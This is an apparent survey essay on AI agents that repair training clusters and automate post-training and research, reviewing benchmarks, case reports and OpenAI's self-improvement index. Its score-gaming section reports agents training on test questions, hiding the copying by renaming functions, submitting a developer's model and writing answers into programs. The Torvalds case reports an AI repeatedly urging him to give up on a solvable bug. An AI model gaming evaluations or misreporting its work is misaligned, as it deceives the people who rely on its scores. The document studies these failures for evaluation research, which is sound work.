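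The same symptom can have very different causes. Wan and colleagues traced 92 hangs, illegal memory accesses and invalid-number errors on jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs. Infrastructure caused 45, and users' code or settings caused 47. Most hangs came from infrastructure (21 of 26), while most illegal memory accesses came from user code (41 of 62). An agent that can read and edit programs has more to do when the fault is in user code.

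Engineers repeatedly stop a long training job to install faster code or adjust the training method, so the 9,582 restarts by staff were not failures. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, partly for this reason. Each restart takes time, and if the job then crashes, engineers must work out whether the new code or the hardware caused the crash.

### What conventional software already recovers

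Meta's research clusters check every server for faults every five minutes. If a serious check fails, for example because a GPU has stopped responding, the scheduler removes the server and restarts its jobs elsewhere. Users don't have to do anything, as long as their code can resume from a checkpoint. A check failed during fewer than 1% of the jobs that finished successfully, so the system raises few false alarms.

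Conventional programs can also diagnose some hangs. The tool in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* maps which GPUs are waiting for which others. A GPU that others are waiting for, but that isn't waiting itself, is the likely cause of the hang. The analysis takes under five seconds, even for a job on 32,000 GPUs. When such a tool gives a clear answer, an agent that reads logs one command at a time has little to add.

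When ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, cannot quickly identify the faulty machine, it saves time by removing a whole group of suspect machines, including some healthy ones, and replacing them with spares that have already passed tests. It can also undo recent code changes. It saves a checkpoint after every training step so that a crash destroys very little work, and this slows training by less than 0.9%. On a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs, productive training took up as much as 97% of the elapsed time.

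For that job, removing every interruption would have raised useful training time by a factor of at most 1/0.97, or 1.03. The same calculation for OPT-175B gives 1/0.44, or about 2.3. A company with good recovery software therefore has little to gain on its largest runs, at least in GPU time. A laboratory without such software could gain much more, but it could get most of that benefit by installing the software.

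Conventional software is less effective when the cause of a failure is unclear. Wan and colleagues report that failures with a clear error message take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. A hung job may log nothing until a time limit expires after 30 or 60 minutes. Engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one such hang by hand. Agents could save some of that labour as well as GPU time.

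Agents could also help with small jobs that nobody is watching. *GPUAlert* describes a job that runs out of GPU memory early in a twelve-hour reservation and does nothing for the rest of it, while its owner assumes it is still training. Its remedy is a simple program that classifies the failure and sends an email. An agent would help more if it also fixed the cause and restarted the job during the night.

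### Benchmarks of incident repair

Several public benchmarks test agents on site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. The faults are in web shops and booking sites rather than training jobs, but both kinds of repair require reading logs, finding the faulty component and changing a live system. The services also run on Kubernetes, as many GPU clusters do.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 such problems. In each one, the benchmark introduces a fault into a running application, such as a wrong network port, a missing setting or a damaged disk sector. The agent can search logs and performance measurements and run Kubernetes commands. It submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair.

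A language model marks the diagnosis against the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, with a pass mark of seven-ninths. Its verdicts matched those of a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program marks the repair by checking that the fault has gone and the service is healthy. The table gives the share of runs in which both were correct:

| Agent and model | All 90 problems | 34 from older benchmarks | 13 new kinds of failure |
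|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 27.5% | 10.3% |

Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, while Stratus is a research system designed for SRE. The older problems come from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. AIOpsLab splits each incident into detection, location, analysis and repair, and scores them separately. In the original versions of both benchmarks, an agent could find the program causing the fault and switch it off. An agent could also pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting the affected programs, without fixing the defect.

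The new kinds of failure include hardware faults, several faults at once, and overloads that continue after their trigger has gone. Every agent did much worse on these, though the scores are imprecise because there were only 13 such problems, with three runs of each. Claude Code's overall score also fell from 60.7% to 53.7% when Clark and colleagues added small, unrelated disturbances. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, even when they had already found evidence of the real cause.

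Agents often repaired a service even after misdiagnosing the failure, succeeding in 22% to 62% of such cases, depending on the agent and conditions. Sometimes the agent noticed that the failure persisted and revised its diagnosis. In other cases it recognized a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy. On a training cluster, this may get a job running again, but a fault that nobody has understood can easily return.

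*SRE-Marathon*, a harder benchmark by Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), introduces about sixty faults over an hour, with around six active at any time. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removes it. The agent receives a list of alerts, many of them overlapping, and has 110 seconds to act in every two-minute interval.

For each fault, the agent can earn three equal shares of credit: one for linking the fault's alerts to an incident, one for naming the service and component responsible, and one for repairing the fault while it is still active. The agent gets credit for a step only if it succeeded at the earlier ones. Attempting a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, would halve the total, but no agent did so.

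Keep-agent, a system that groups alerts by fixed rules and calls a language model once per interval, scored highest, with 41.3 out of 100. A program with no language model came second, with 33.5, and repaired the largest share of faults, though only 2.4%. In one incident, Claude Code correctly identified the service at fault but tried three other changes before the right one. Its repair began two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late to count. In some runs, agents left users with more errors and delays than if nobody had acted.

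These scores probably understate what agents could do on a training cluster. Tian and colleagues used cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and spent less than $8 per run. Faults also occurred 30 times as often as the estimated rate for 100,000 GPUs, which is one every half hour. A simple agent handled no faults from start to finish at full load, but it handled 6.7% in runs with ten faults and 16.7% in runs with five. Those runs also differed in other ways, so the lower load may not explain the whole improvement.

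### Problems that delayed OpenAI's own research

OpenAI has tested its models on problems from its own research, which bears more directly on how much agents speed up AI development. One test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day, including unexplained slowdowns, strange measurements during training and subtle bugs. The model receives the code and the affected run's records, and has one attempt to explain the cause.

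In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the older GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score, 5.8%, ahead of GPT-5.5. This is the latest published result, because OpenAI then dropped the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. The low score therefore reflects flaws in the test as well as the models' weaknesses, and it is poor evidence that current agents cannot solve such problems.

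OpenAI still uses a related test based on 41 real bugs from its research experiments. Experienced researchers originally took hours to days to fix each one. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. This large improvement between two models released in the same year suggests that the SRE results from older or cheaper models may already be out of date.

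Astra's score is still below OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement, which the company equates with a capable mid-career research engineer. The score does not mean that Astra can replace such an engineer for 78% of debugging. OpenAI's analysis of GPT-5.5 found that reliability fell on bugs that had taken people longer to solve. That analysis counted a partial explanation as a pass if it would have let the researcher continue working. Such help can still save hours or days, minus the time it takes to check the answer and complete the fix.

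### How an agent diagnoses a training job

A runbook is a written procedure for handling a particular kind of fault. *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) describes three that the chipmaker AMD publishes for agents such as Claude Code. The first covers reading a job's log and classifying the failure. The second covers examining a database of measurements from the GPUs, CPUs, network, storage and training program, all on the same timeline. The third covers analyzing slow calculations. An engineer describes the problem in a sentence, and the agent selects the runbook.

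In one case, a job on 24 servers with 192 GPUs was running without errors but too slowly, and an engineer asked the agent why. The diagnosis went as follows:

1. The agent read the log and confirmed that training was still progressing.
2. It plotted the speed over time. Each GPU had started at about 3,290 tokens (pieces of text) per second, dropped to 2,620, recovered, and then dropped to 2,520. A wrong setting would probably have slowed the job from the start, so this pattern pointed to something in the environment.
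3. It compared the servers' measurements. Most were normal, but the network cards on a few servers were sending large amounts of data again after failed attempts.
4. It matched these bursts to the changes in speed and named four servers to exclude.

The engineer then resubmitted the job without those servers, and the speed returned to 3,287. The slowdown had reduced output by as much as losing about 45 GPUs would have.

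Sometimes the error message was wrong. Another job stopped with a report that two of its processes had crashed. The agent noticed that one of them had logged its own crash, which a crashed process could not do. It then checked the 15 minutes in which the two had supposedly been dead and found that their GPUs had drawn about 900 watts throughout, the same as a healthy neighbour. The processes had been training normally, and a flaw in the monitoring software had caused a false alarm.

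In another case, training slowed at around step 450 although every hardware measurement was normal. The agent found that the model had changed how it distributed work among its internal components, which increased communication between GPUs. Nothing needed repair, but the diagnosis could save an engineer from searching for a hardware fault.

Huang and Gu present five successful cases but no overall success rate. Several of the five needed repeated analysis and correction before the cause was clear. Huang and Gu warn that the agent can fail to find an answer when measurements are missing and that simultaneous faults can mislead it, which fits the results of *SRE-Marathon*. Much of the expertise is also in the runbooks, which record the methods of senior engineers. The team revises them when a diagnosis fails.

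AMD's recommended setup does not let the agent submit, cancel or change jobs, so that a mistake cannot disrupt the cluster. As a result, a fault at night goes unrepaired until a person acts, even if the agent diagnoses it within minutes. In ASCEND, by contrast, Liu and colleagues let their agent submit jobs directly. They separately tested an optional program that checks job requests against the cluster's rules. It rejected 29 of 30 forbidden requests and held the other for approval, but it also refused 3 of 14 legitimate ones. Automatic checks could let agents act at night, though they would also delay some legitimate jobs.

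### Linus Torvalds and the Intel driver bug

Finding a bug in a driver's own code is much harder than reloading or reinstalling the driver. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug* (2026) reports that Torvalds, the creator of Linux, found such a bug with help from AI.

His computer had an Intel graphics card and showed only a black screen. The driver reserves part of the card's memory for itself and lets other programs use everything below it. But it rounded the reserved part's starting address up to the next multiple of 128 KiB. The rounded address could be higher than the real one, so the driver gave out memory that it needed itself. The first program to draw on the screen failed, restarted and failed again.

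The investigation took 18 kernel restarts and 24 patches that added debugging code. The AI wrote the debugging code and analysed the output, while Torvalds directed the work. The AI repeatedly concluded that the problem was impossible to solve and suggested writing a report instead, but Torvalds told it to continue each time. The fix changed one instruction from rounding up to rounding down, and the AI wrote the long message documenting the change.

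The AI did much of the tedious work, but the investigation would probably have ended early without Torvalds. He is one of the world's most experienced kernel programmers, and another user might have accepted the advice to give up. The case is evidence that AI can help an expert through a long debugging session, but weaker evidence that an agent could have found the bug alone. The driver was also running a desktop display, not a training job.

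### Broken hardware and silent errors

An agent with the right permissions can fully repair a wrong setting, a bug or a mismatched driver. If a GPU or network card has physically failed, the agent can only take it out of service and move the job. The four servers in AMD's slow job still needed attention after the job had recovered. *ReviveMoE* cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many of the failures require repair by the manufacturer. Faster diagnosis gets the remaining machines back to work sooner, but it does not replace lost capacity. It might also help a company avoid removing healthy machines along with faulty ones, as ByteRobust sometimes does.

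An agent must recognise that hardware is broken before it can isolate it. Clark and colleagues tested agents on a problem in which a disk occasionally failed to read data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's code in every run, and neither tried to examine the disk. On a training cluster, an agent that made this mistake could spend hours changing correct code while the bad machine stayed in use.

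Silent data corruption is harder still to trace, because one wrong number from a faulty chip can spread through the whole model without any error message. The fault may not recur when engineers test the machine. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs responsible for one such error. The 148 incidents with invalid numbers in ByteDance's records include only errors that became visible. If the wrong numbers look plausible, the job keeps running, and an agent that checks only whether the job is running will miss the error.

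An exact comparison can reveal such errors. Liu and colleagues had their agent speed up a published program that simulates geophysical flows, and required the output to stay identical to the last bit. The comparison exposed a bug in the original program that had been silently deleting part of the flow and changing the results. When ByteDance's engineers change a training job's code, they similarly repeat several steps and compare the model's error with the earlier values, bit for bit. This can catch a new mistake, but not one present in both runs.

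## Tests of agents that train and improve models

To test whether agents can improve models, and not just keep training jobs running, researchers give an agent some GPUs, a starting model or program, and a deadline, then score the result automatically. The agent chooses which experiments to run toward a goal that people set.

### RE-Bench

METR published an early test of this kind, RE-Bench, in 2024. It has seven environments, each a research-engineering problem with a numerical score. The problems require training models, analysing data and refining a solution over up to eight hours. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts. CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench*, a summary on a site that tracks AI benchmarks, reports that the best models at the time stopped making progress after about two hours, while the experts kept improving.

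The test has since become too easy for the strongest agents. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses run logs that METR released and counts each run as a success or a failure. Success rates were 9% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes the larger task set that includes RE-Bench as nearly saturated, meaning it can barely measure further progress.

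The success rates are a rough guide to differences between models. There are only seven problems, and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded only 25% of the time, less often than the older GPT-5. The rates also don't show how far a run beat the pass mark.

### PostTrainBench: ten hours on one GPU

Agents still have room to improve on *PostTrainBench*. An agent has ten hours on an NVIDIA H100 GPU to train a base model, which has only been pretrained, for a target test. It has internet access but gets no training data or starter code. The benchmark pairs each of four base models of up to 4 billion parameters with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations. The agent may not train on the test's own questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model. A language model checks each run, and any run that breaks these rules receives the untrained model's score.

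In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The agent checked the GPU and ran the test on the base model, which solved none of 20 sample problems. It then found a public set of programming examples and wrote a training program that filtered out examples resembling the test questions. The first training run, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through.

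With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the training finished. The scoring program then crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded the file. The trained model now solved 28.7% of the problems, and a final run on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model. The agent spent much of that time troubleshooting, and its worst mistake was starting a training run too long for the time available.

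To combine the results, *PostTrainBench* averages each test's scores over the four base models and then takes a weighted average of the seven tests. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

The official score belongs to the version that the model's own developer post-trained and released. With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same amount, about 6.2 points. A single percentage point therefore counts about three times as much in competition mathematics, where the gap is 27 points, as in function calling, where it is 84. (Function calling means writing a correct command for another program.)

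In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2, against 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for the official ones. A comparison in *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It puts TrainExplorer, a system of several agents that all run on the model GLM-5.2, at 39.0:

| Test | Base models | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official models |
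|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
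| Weighted average | 7.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The best agents closed 36% of the gap at first and 72% about eight months later. The comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra, so stronger models may already score higher.

Some of the early gain was easy to get, because a base model can often produce the right answer but in a form that the scoring program rejects. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, without any training, raises the base models' average score from 7.5 to 18.1. Only five of the 22 agent configurations in the March results scored higher than that. According to *PostTrainBench*, agents should be able to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Approaching 50 would probably require reinforcement learning, training on the output of stronger models, or new methods. The leading agents now score above 30, and most of the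 remaining room for improvement is in competition mathematics, writing and medical conversations.

The official models are an imperfect comparison for the agent's models. Their developers use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training, while the agent has ten. But the agent makes a separate model for each test, whereas a developer needs one model that can chat, write code, refuse dangerous requests and work in many languages. This helps explain why agents beat the official models at function calling but trail far behind at writing. A high score on *PostTrainBench* is therefore not evidence that an agent could build a general-purpose assistant.

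The agents in the March results also tried few methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and focused on improving their data and settings. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, usually as a second stage. Many agents stopped long before the deadline, some after two or three hours.

### How much depends on the scaffold

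The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in Codex and 7.7 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a scaffold could also supply the working habits of experienced engineers.

AutoTrainess gives the agent written procedures and tools for each stage. Before training, the agent must check how the test questions are formatted and filter its training data for duplicates and possible leaks from the test. It must use one fixed training program and try a small run before a full one. After training, it samples 15 answers at random and classifies the failures as problems with the data, the training or the way it ran the model. Then it logs the experiment and sets an aim for the next one.

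| Model and scaffold | Without AutoTrainess | With AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21 | 26.94 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 |

The weaker model gained about twice as much as GPT-5.4. Yu and colleagues also removed the procedures one group at a time, using GPT-5.4 and a single base model, Qwen3-4B. The plain agent scored 26.7, and the complete set of procedures raised that to 32.6. Without the evaluation procedures, the score fell to 24.0 and the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. Without the training procedures, the score fell to 20.2. Both scores are lower than the plain agent's, so a partial set of procedures may be worse than none, though chance variation between runs could account for some of the difference.

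Scores for GPT-5.4 in plain Codex vary considerably. It scored 23.2 in the runs by Yu and colleagues, who used an H20 GPU instead of an H100, 20.2 in *PostTrainBench*, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and 19.0 in the *TrainExplorer* comparison. This 4.2-point range is larger than the 3.7 points that AutoTrainess added. The 7.5-point gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more convincing.

TrainExplorer changes how the agent searches. One agent picks candidate methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. Others propose an experiment, carry it out and analyse it, changing only one component at a time to identify what caused any change in the score. TrainExplorer scored 39.0 with GLM-5.2, while Anthropic's Claude Code scored 31.7 with the same model. The rate at which the agent switched training strategy rose from 9.5% to 37.5%. Moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 within Claude Code added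 4.3 points, so a better scaffold can raise the score more than a new version of the model.

People wrote the procedures in AutoTrainess and the papers in TrainExplorer's library, so the scores reflect human experience as well as the model's own ability. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an attempt to move that experience into the model. RSI-Dojo generates many post-training tasks for agents to practice on, and records of their work can then serve as training data for the next agent.

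### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, which Belio tried at Red Hat, gives an agent the much narrower job of improving one file of training code through repeated five-minute training runs. The agent reads the results so far before each change, and the data and scoring code stay fixed.

Every run gets the same amount of time, regardless of how many training steps it completes. A change can therefore succeed by making each step either faster or more useful. The loop's weakness is that it accepts only immediate improvements. If two changes help together but do harm separately, the agent will reject whichever it tries first.

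In a longer trial by Karpathy, an agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements, or about one for every 35 experiments. Together, the improvements made training about 11% faster. In Belio's replication, the agent kept about one change in seven. Karpathy measured speed and Belio measured prediction error, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable.

A count of accepted changes can also be misleading, because training results vary by chance. If an agent tries 700 useless changes and each has a 1% chance of looking like an improvement, it will accept about seven. Repeating the promising experiments with different random starting values would expose most of these false gains, but would use more GPU time. The combined 11% is better evidence than the number of changes because it measures all of them together.

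If software efficiency triples every year, as in the estimates by Ho and Whitfill, an 11% speed-up equals about five weeks of normal progress. This assumes the same gain on the models that AI companies build, but the 11% came from a far smaller model.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. *PostTrainBench* cites a 2025 benchmark based on the contest, in which the best agents recovered only 46% of the speed-up that human contestants had achieved, even with hints. That result predates all the models in the November comparison above.

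### Whether gains on small models carry over

Karpathy's agent looked for improvements using a model with 12 layers, and he reported that they also worked on one with 24. This is encouraging, but both models are tiny by the standards of AI companies. Choices that work best in short training runs may also not be best in longer ones. In Belio's trial, the agent chose smaller batches of data over a larger model, but the larger model might have done better with more than five minutes of training.

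An agent that judges every idea on a five-minute run would also discard a method that helps only at scale. Some problems, like Lablup's storage bottleneck, do not appear at all in a small test. *PostTrainBench* lists its use of a single GPU as a limitation because real post-training may run across many machines.

Companies rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The usual safeguard is to repeat an experiment at several sizes and check whether the gain holds. Agents can make the first search very easy, but the larger confirming runs still need GPUs, so an agent that produces hundreds of promising results from small experiments may only lengthen the queue for GPUs.

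### How well agents use their GPUs

Agents can also use GPU time without learning anything from it. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) measures how much they waste. In each of the benchmark's nine tasks, the agent must report the result of a set of experiments, and in most it has four GPUs. Running hundreds of these trials on real hardware would be very expensive, so Pakhomov and colleagues built a simulated GPU that replays recorded runs. An eight-hour job still takes eight hours and returns the numbers from the original run. The benchmark divides the time the agent takes to reach a correct answer by the time a careful schedule would take.

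Without help, eight models spent 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work. The GPUs sat idle for the other 26%. One run in four took at least twice as long as the careful schedule, and one in fourteen took more than four times as long.

Most of the unneeded work came from experiments whose outcome no longer mattered. In one task, the agent had to decide which of nine optimizers, the methods that update a model's parameters, met a standard for speed and error. Within half an hour, it was clear that eight could not pass. A careful engineer would drop them then and finish in 4.0 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 50 available training runs, which took 19.0 hours. Its answer was correct, and the GPUs were busy 93% of the time, so the usual measure of GPU use would not have revealed the wasted work. The agent's own model cost about $2 to run, and the GPUs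 cost about $520.

Idle time often came from running jobs in a poor order. Another task requires 40 evaluations, one of which takes 8.1 hours. That evaluation is 36th on the list, and the files don't give its length. An agent that works down the list starts it near the end, and the other three GPUs then sit idle for hours.

When Pakhomov and colleagues told the agents to keep every GPU busy, the share of unneeded work rose from 21% to 26%. When they supplied a job scheduler, it rose to 25%. The same remedies had worked on plain lists of jobs, where every job was necessary. On those lists, one added sentence cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's typical time from 1.45 times that of the best schedule to 1.02 times. But answering a research question also requires deciding which jobs to drop, and a scheduler can only arrange the jobs it is given.

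Combining planning with ordinary code worked much better. Before anything runs, the agent writes down which jobs are needed to answer the question and which early results would make others unnecessary. An ordinary program then starts the jobs in a good order, stops those that no longer matter and calls the agent only when a result needs judgement. Across five models, this removed more than 80% of the extra time. With four of the five, a run cost less than $15 in model fees and freed up to 57 GPU-hours.

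The 52% figure probably isn't typical of AI research. If it were, removing all the waste would let researchers answer nearly twice as many questions with the same GPUs. But Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which the waste persisted and dropped twelve designs that showed too little of it. The schedules used for comparison were also built with information that the agents lacked, such as how long each job would take. In a separate 104-hour post-training project that they cite, GPUs spent less than 1% of their time waiting for the agent.

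The benchmark includes no human teams, so it cannot show whether agents are more wasteful than people. People waste GPU time too. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a company's cluster, in which successful jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time after their error was already within 0.1% of its lowest value.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI has its own tests based on real AI research tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the tests cover debugging research systems, improving GPU code and training methods, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. OpenAI combines the results into an index of recursive self-improvement.

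GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher on the index than GPT-5.5. Terra and Luna, the smaller and cheaper models in the same family, also beat GPT-5.5. The index covers more kinds of work than *PostTrainBench*, but its tasks are internal, so outsiders cannot check how hard they are or repeat the measurement.

The index measures how well a model performs tasks that could contribute to a feedback loop, but despite its name, it does not measure the loop itself. Converting a 16.2-point rise into an acceleration factor requires knowing how much of OpenAI's research these tasks represent and how much checking the results need. OpenAI judged that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The later GPT-6 Astra's score on research bugs covers only debugging, so it is not comparable with the index.

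### Score-gaming and what a fixed score leaves out

An agent can sometimes raise its score without making the model better. The language model that checked the *PostTrainBench* runs flagged 23 such cases across five agents in one audit. Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions in the copied problems, which made the copying harder to notice. After repeatedly failing to train a usable model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's official version.

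Some violations look more like mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the function-calling test because the public dataset stores the test questions under the name "train". In another run, the same agent noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. At about the seventh hour, after several failures, it did so. The rule had probably dropped out of the text that the model could still see. The score is too high whether or not the violation was intentional. The checker can miss violations or flag runs that followed the rules.

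Keeping the final scoring away from the agent helps prevent cheating. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published models for scientific problems such as carbon forecasting in ecology and the detection of cones in images of Mars. In a pilot study that used the original code, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting only favourable results or writing the answers directly into the program. For the main study, the researchers repaired the code and hid the test data. A separate agent scored each submission, and another inspected the run for cheating. The inspecting agents caught every known case from the pilot and flagged no run in the main study.

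Even an honestly earned score measures only part of research. In the main study, each agent had eight GPUs and twelve hours, and on each of the 20 benchmarks at least one agent beat the published result. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by 10.4% on average. Almost all the gains came from standard engineering, such as adjusting the learning rate, enlarging the model or swapping one component for another, and ideas specific to the scientific problem were rare. On the Mars images, for example, replacing the object detector with another well-known one raised the accuracy score from 16.5 to 30.4.

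Such engineering is useful, and human researchers do much of it. But in all these tests, someone had already chosen the problem and decided what would count as progress. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes a similar divide in agents' work at AI companies. Agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but they are much weaker at strategic judgement.

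Part of this narrowness comes from how the agents work, and written advice can reduce it. Zhong and colleagues gave the agents guidance on generating research ideas and managing experiments, along with regular checklists. Claude Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. The agents also proposed more varied changes that drew more on the scientific problem.

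## Case reports of agents running training jobs and whole research projects

A case report follows one agent, or a few, through a real project. One success shows that an agent can do a piece of work, but it is poor evidence of how often agents succeed, because failed attempts may go unpublished. Case reports also rarely show how much time the agent saved, because nobody did the same project without an agent.

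### GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, its staff said that the flagship model, Sol, had autonomously post-trained Luna, the cheapest model in the family. The Decoder reported that a researcher gave Sol a short prompt through Codex, telling it to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and check that the run was working. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said at the launch that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this, and that an automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

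Two days later Jason Liu, also of OpenAI, described a smaller job. Most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and Sol's task was to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job, not to devise a training recipe. Liu still called this a huge deal and estimated that two staff researchers would otherwise have needed perhaps two more weeks.

In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which Nikola Jurkovic, a co-author of RE-Bench, asked whether Sol had only made small changes to a scheduler file and started a run in a controlled environment, separate from Luna's actual post-training. Ted Sanders of OpenAI replied that Sol had come nowhere near rebuilding the company's infrastructure and data, but had done much more than start a finished system. Sanders added that the task had previously needed skilled employees. The reply leaves unclear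 whether the Luna that customers use came out of Sol's run. Mowshowitz judged the feat "impressive but overstated".

The public evidence for the run consists only of a partly redacted prompt and several statements by employees. firesidealpha's *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch* quotes a presenter as saying that a researcher used the prompt "to have Sol kick off a post-training job for Luna", which fits Liu's account better than the headline does. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-5.6* (2026), does not mention the run, and Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of it in the 81-page system card. OpenAI has not shown how many attempts Sol needed or how the resulting model compared with one that people had post-trained.

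According to these accounts, people had already decided to create Luna and had chosen its purpose and training methods. Sol then started the job they had specified, with some freedom over the settings and hardware. None of the accounts describes Sol comparing methods or running a series of experiments towards a goal. The case is good evidence that an agent can apply a known procedure to a new model, including making the choices that a junior colleague would have to ask about.

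The scores behind OpenAI's self-improvement index fit this reading. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 68.3% on debugging research systems, up from 50% for GPT-5.5, and 50.3% on a light version of *PostTrainBench*, up from 38.8%. On NanoGPT, a component named after the small model used in the public speedrun, Sol scored only 9.7%, up from 2.7%.

### The CRUX shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues' CRUX project tested agents on whole research questions, a much broader job than adapting an existing recipe. In their method, called shadow evaluation, researchers with an unpublished paper write down its central question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent works on the question and writes its own paper, which the researchers grade as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the original findings because they are not yet online.

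Other groups have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. In 2025 Sakana, an AI company, submitted three to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But acceptance is partly luck. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

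CRUX used two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- The Personas paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's parameters. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and a test of some behaviour it had not directly trained.
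- The TabPFN paper, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they have seen. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops and stays quiet when the change in the data is harmless. The alarm also had to depend on something special about this kind of model.

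Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the scaffold OpenClaw. It had a Linux machine, access to the web, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credits for renting GPUs. The deadline was five days, later extended to six. The agent could hand work to subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

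### What the agents managed without help

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected outside reviews through a browser and an email account, and produced fully formatted papers. In the TabPFN project, four rented GPU machines kept crashing and restarting. The agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and got the machines working. Unlike the faults in the repair benchmarks, this one came up in the middle of a longer job, and nobody had planted it or told the agent to look for a fault.

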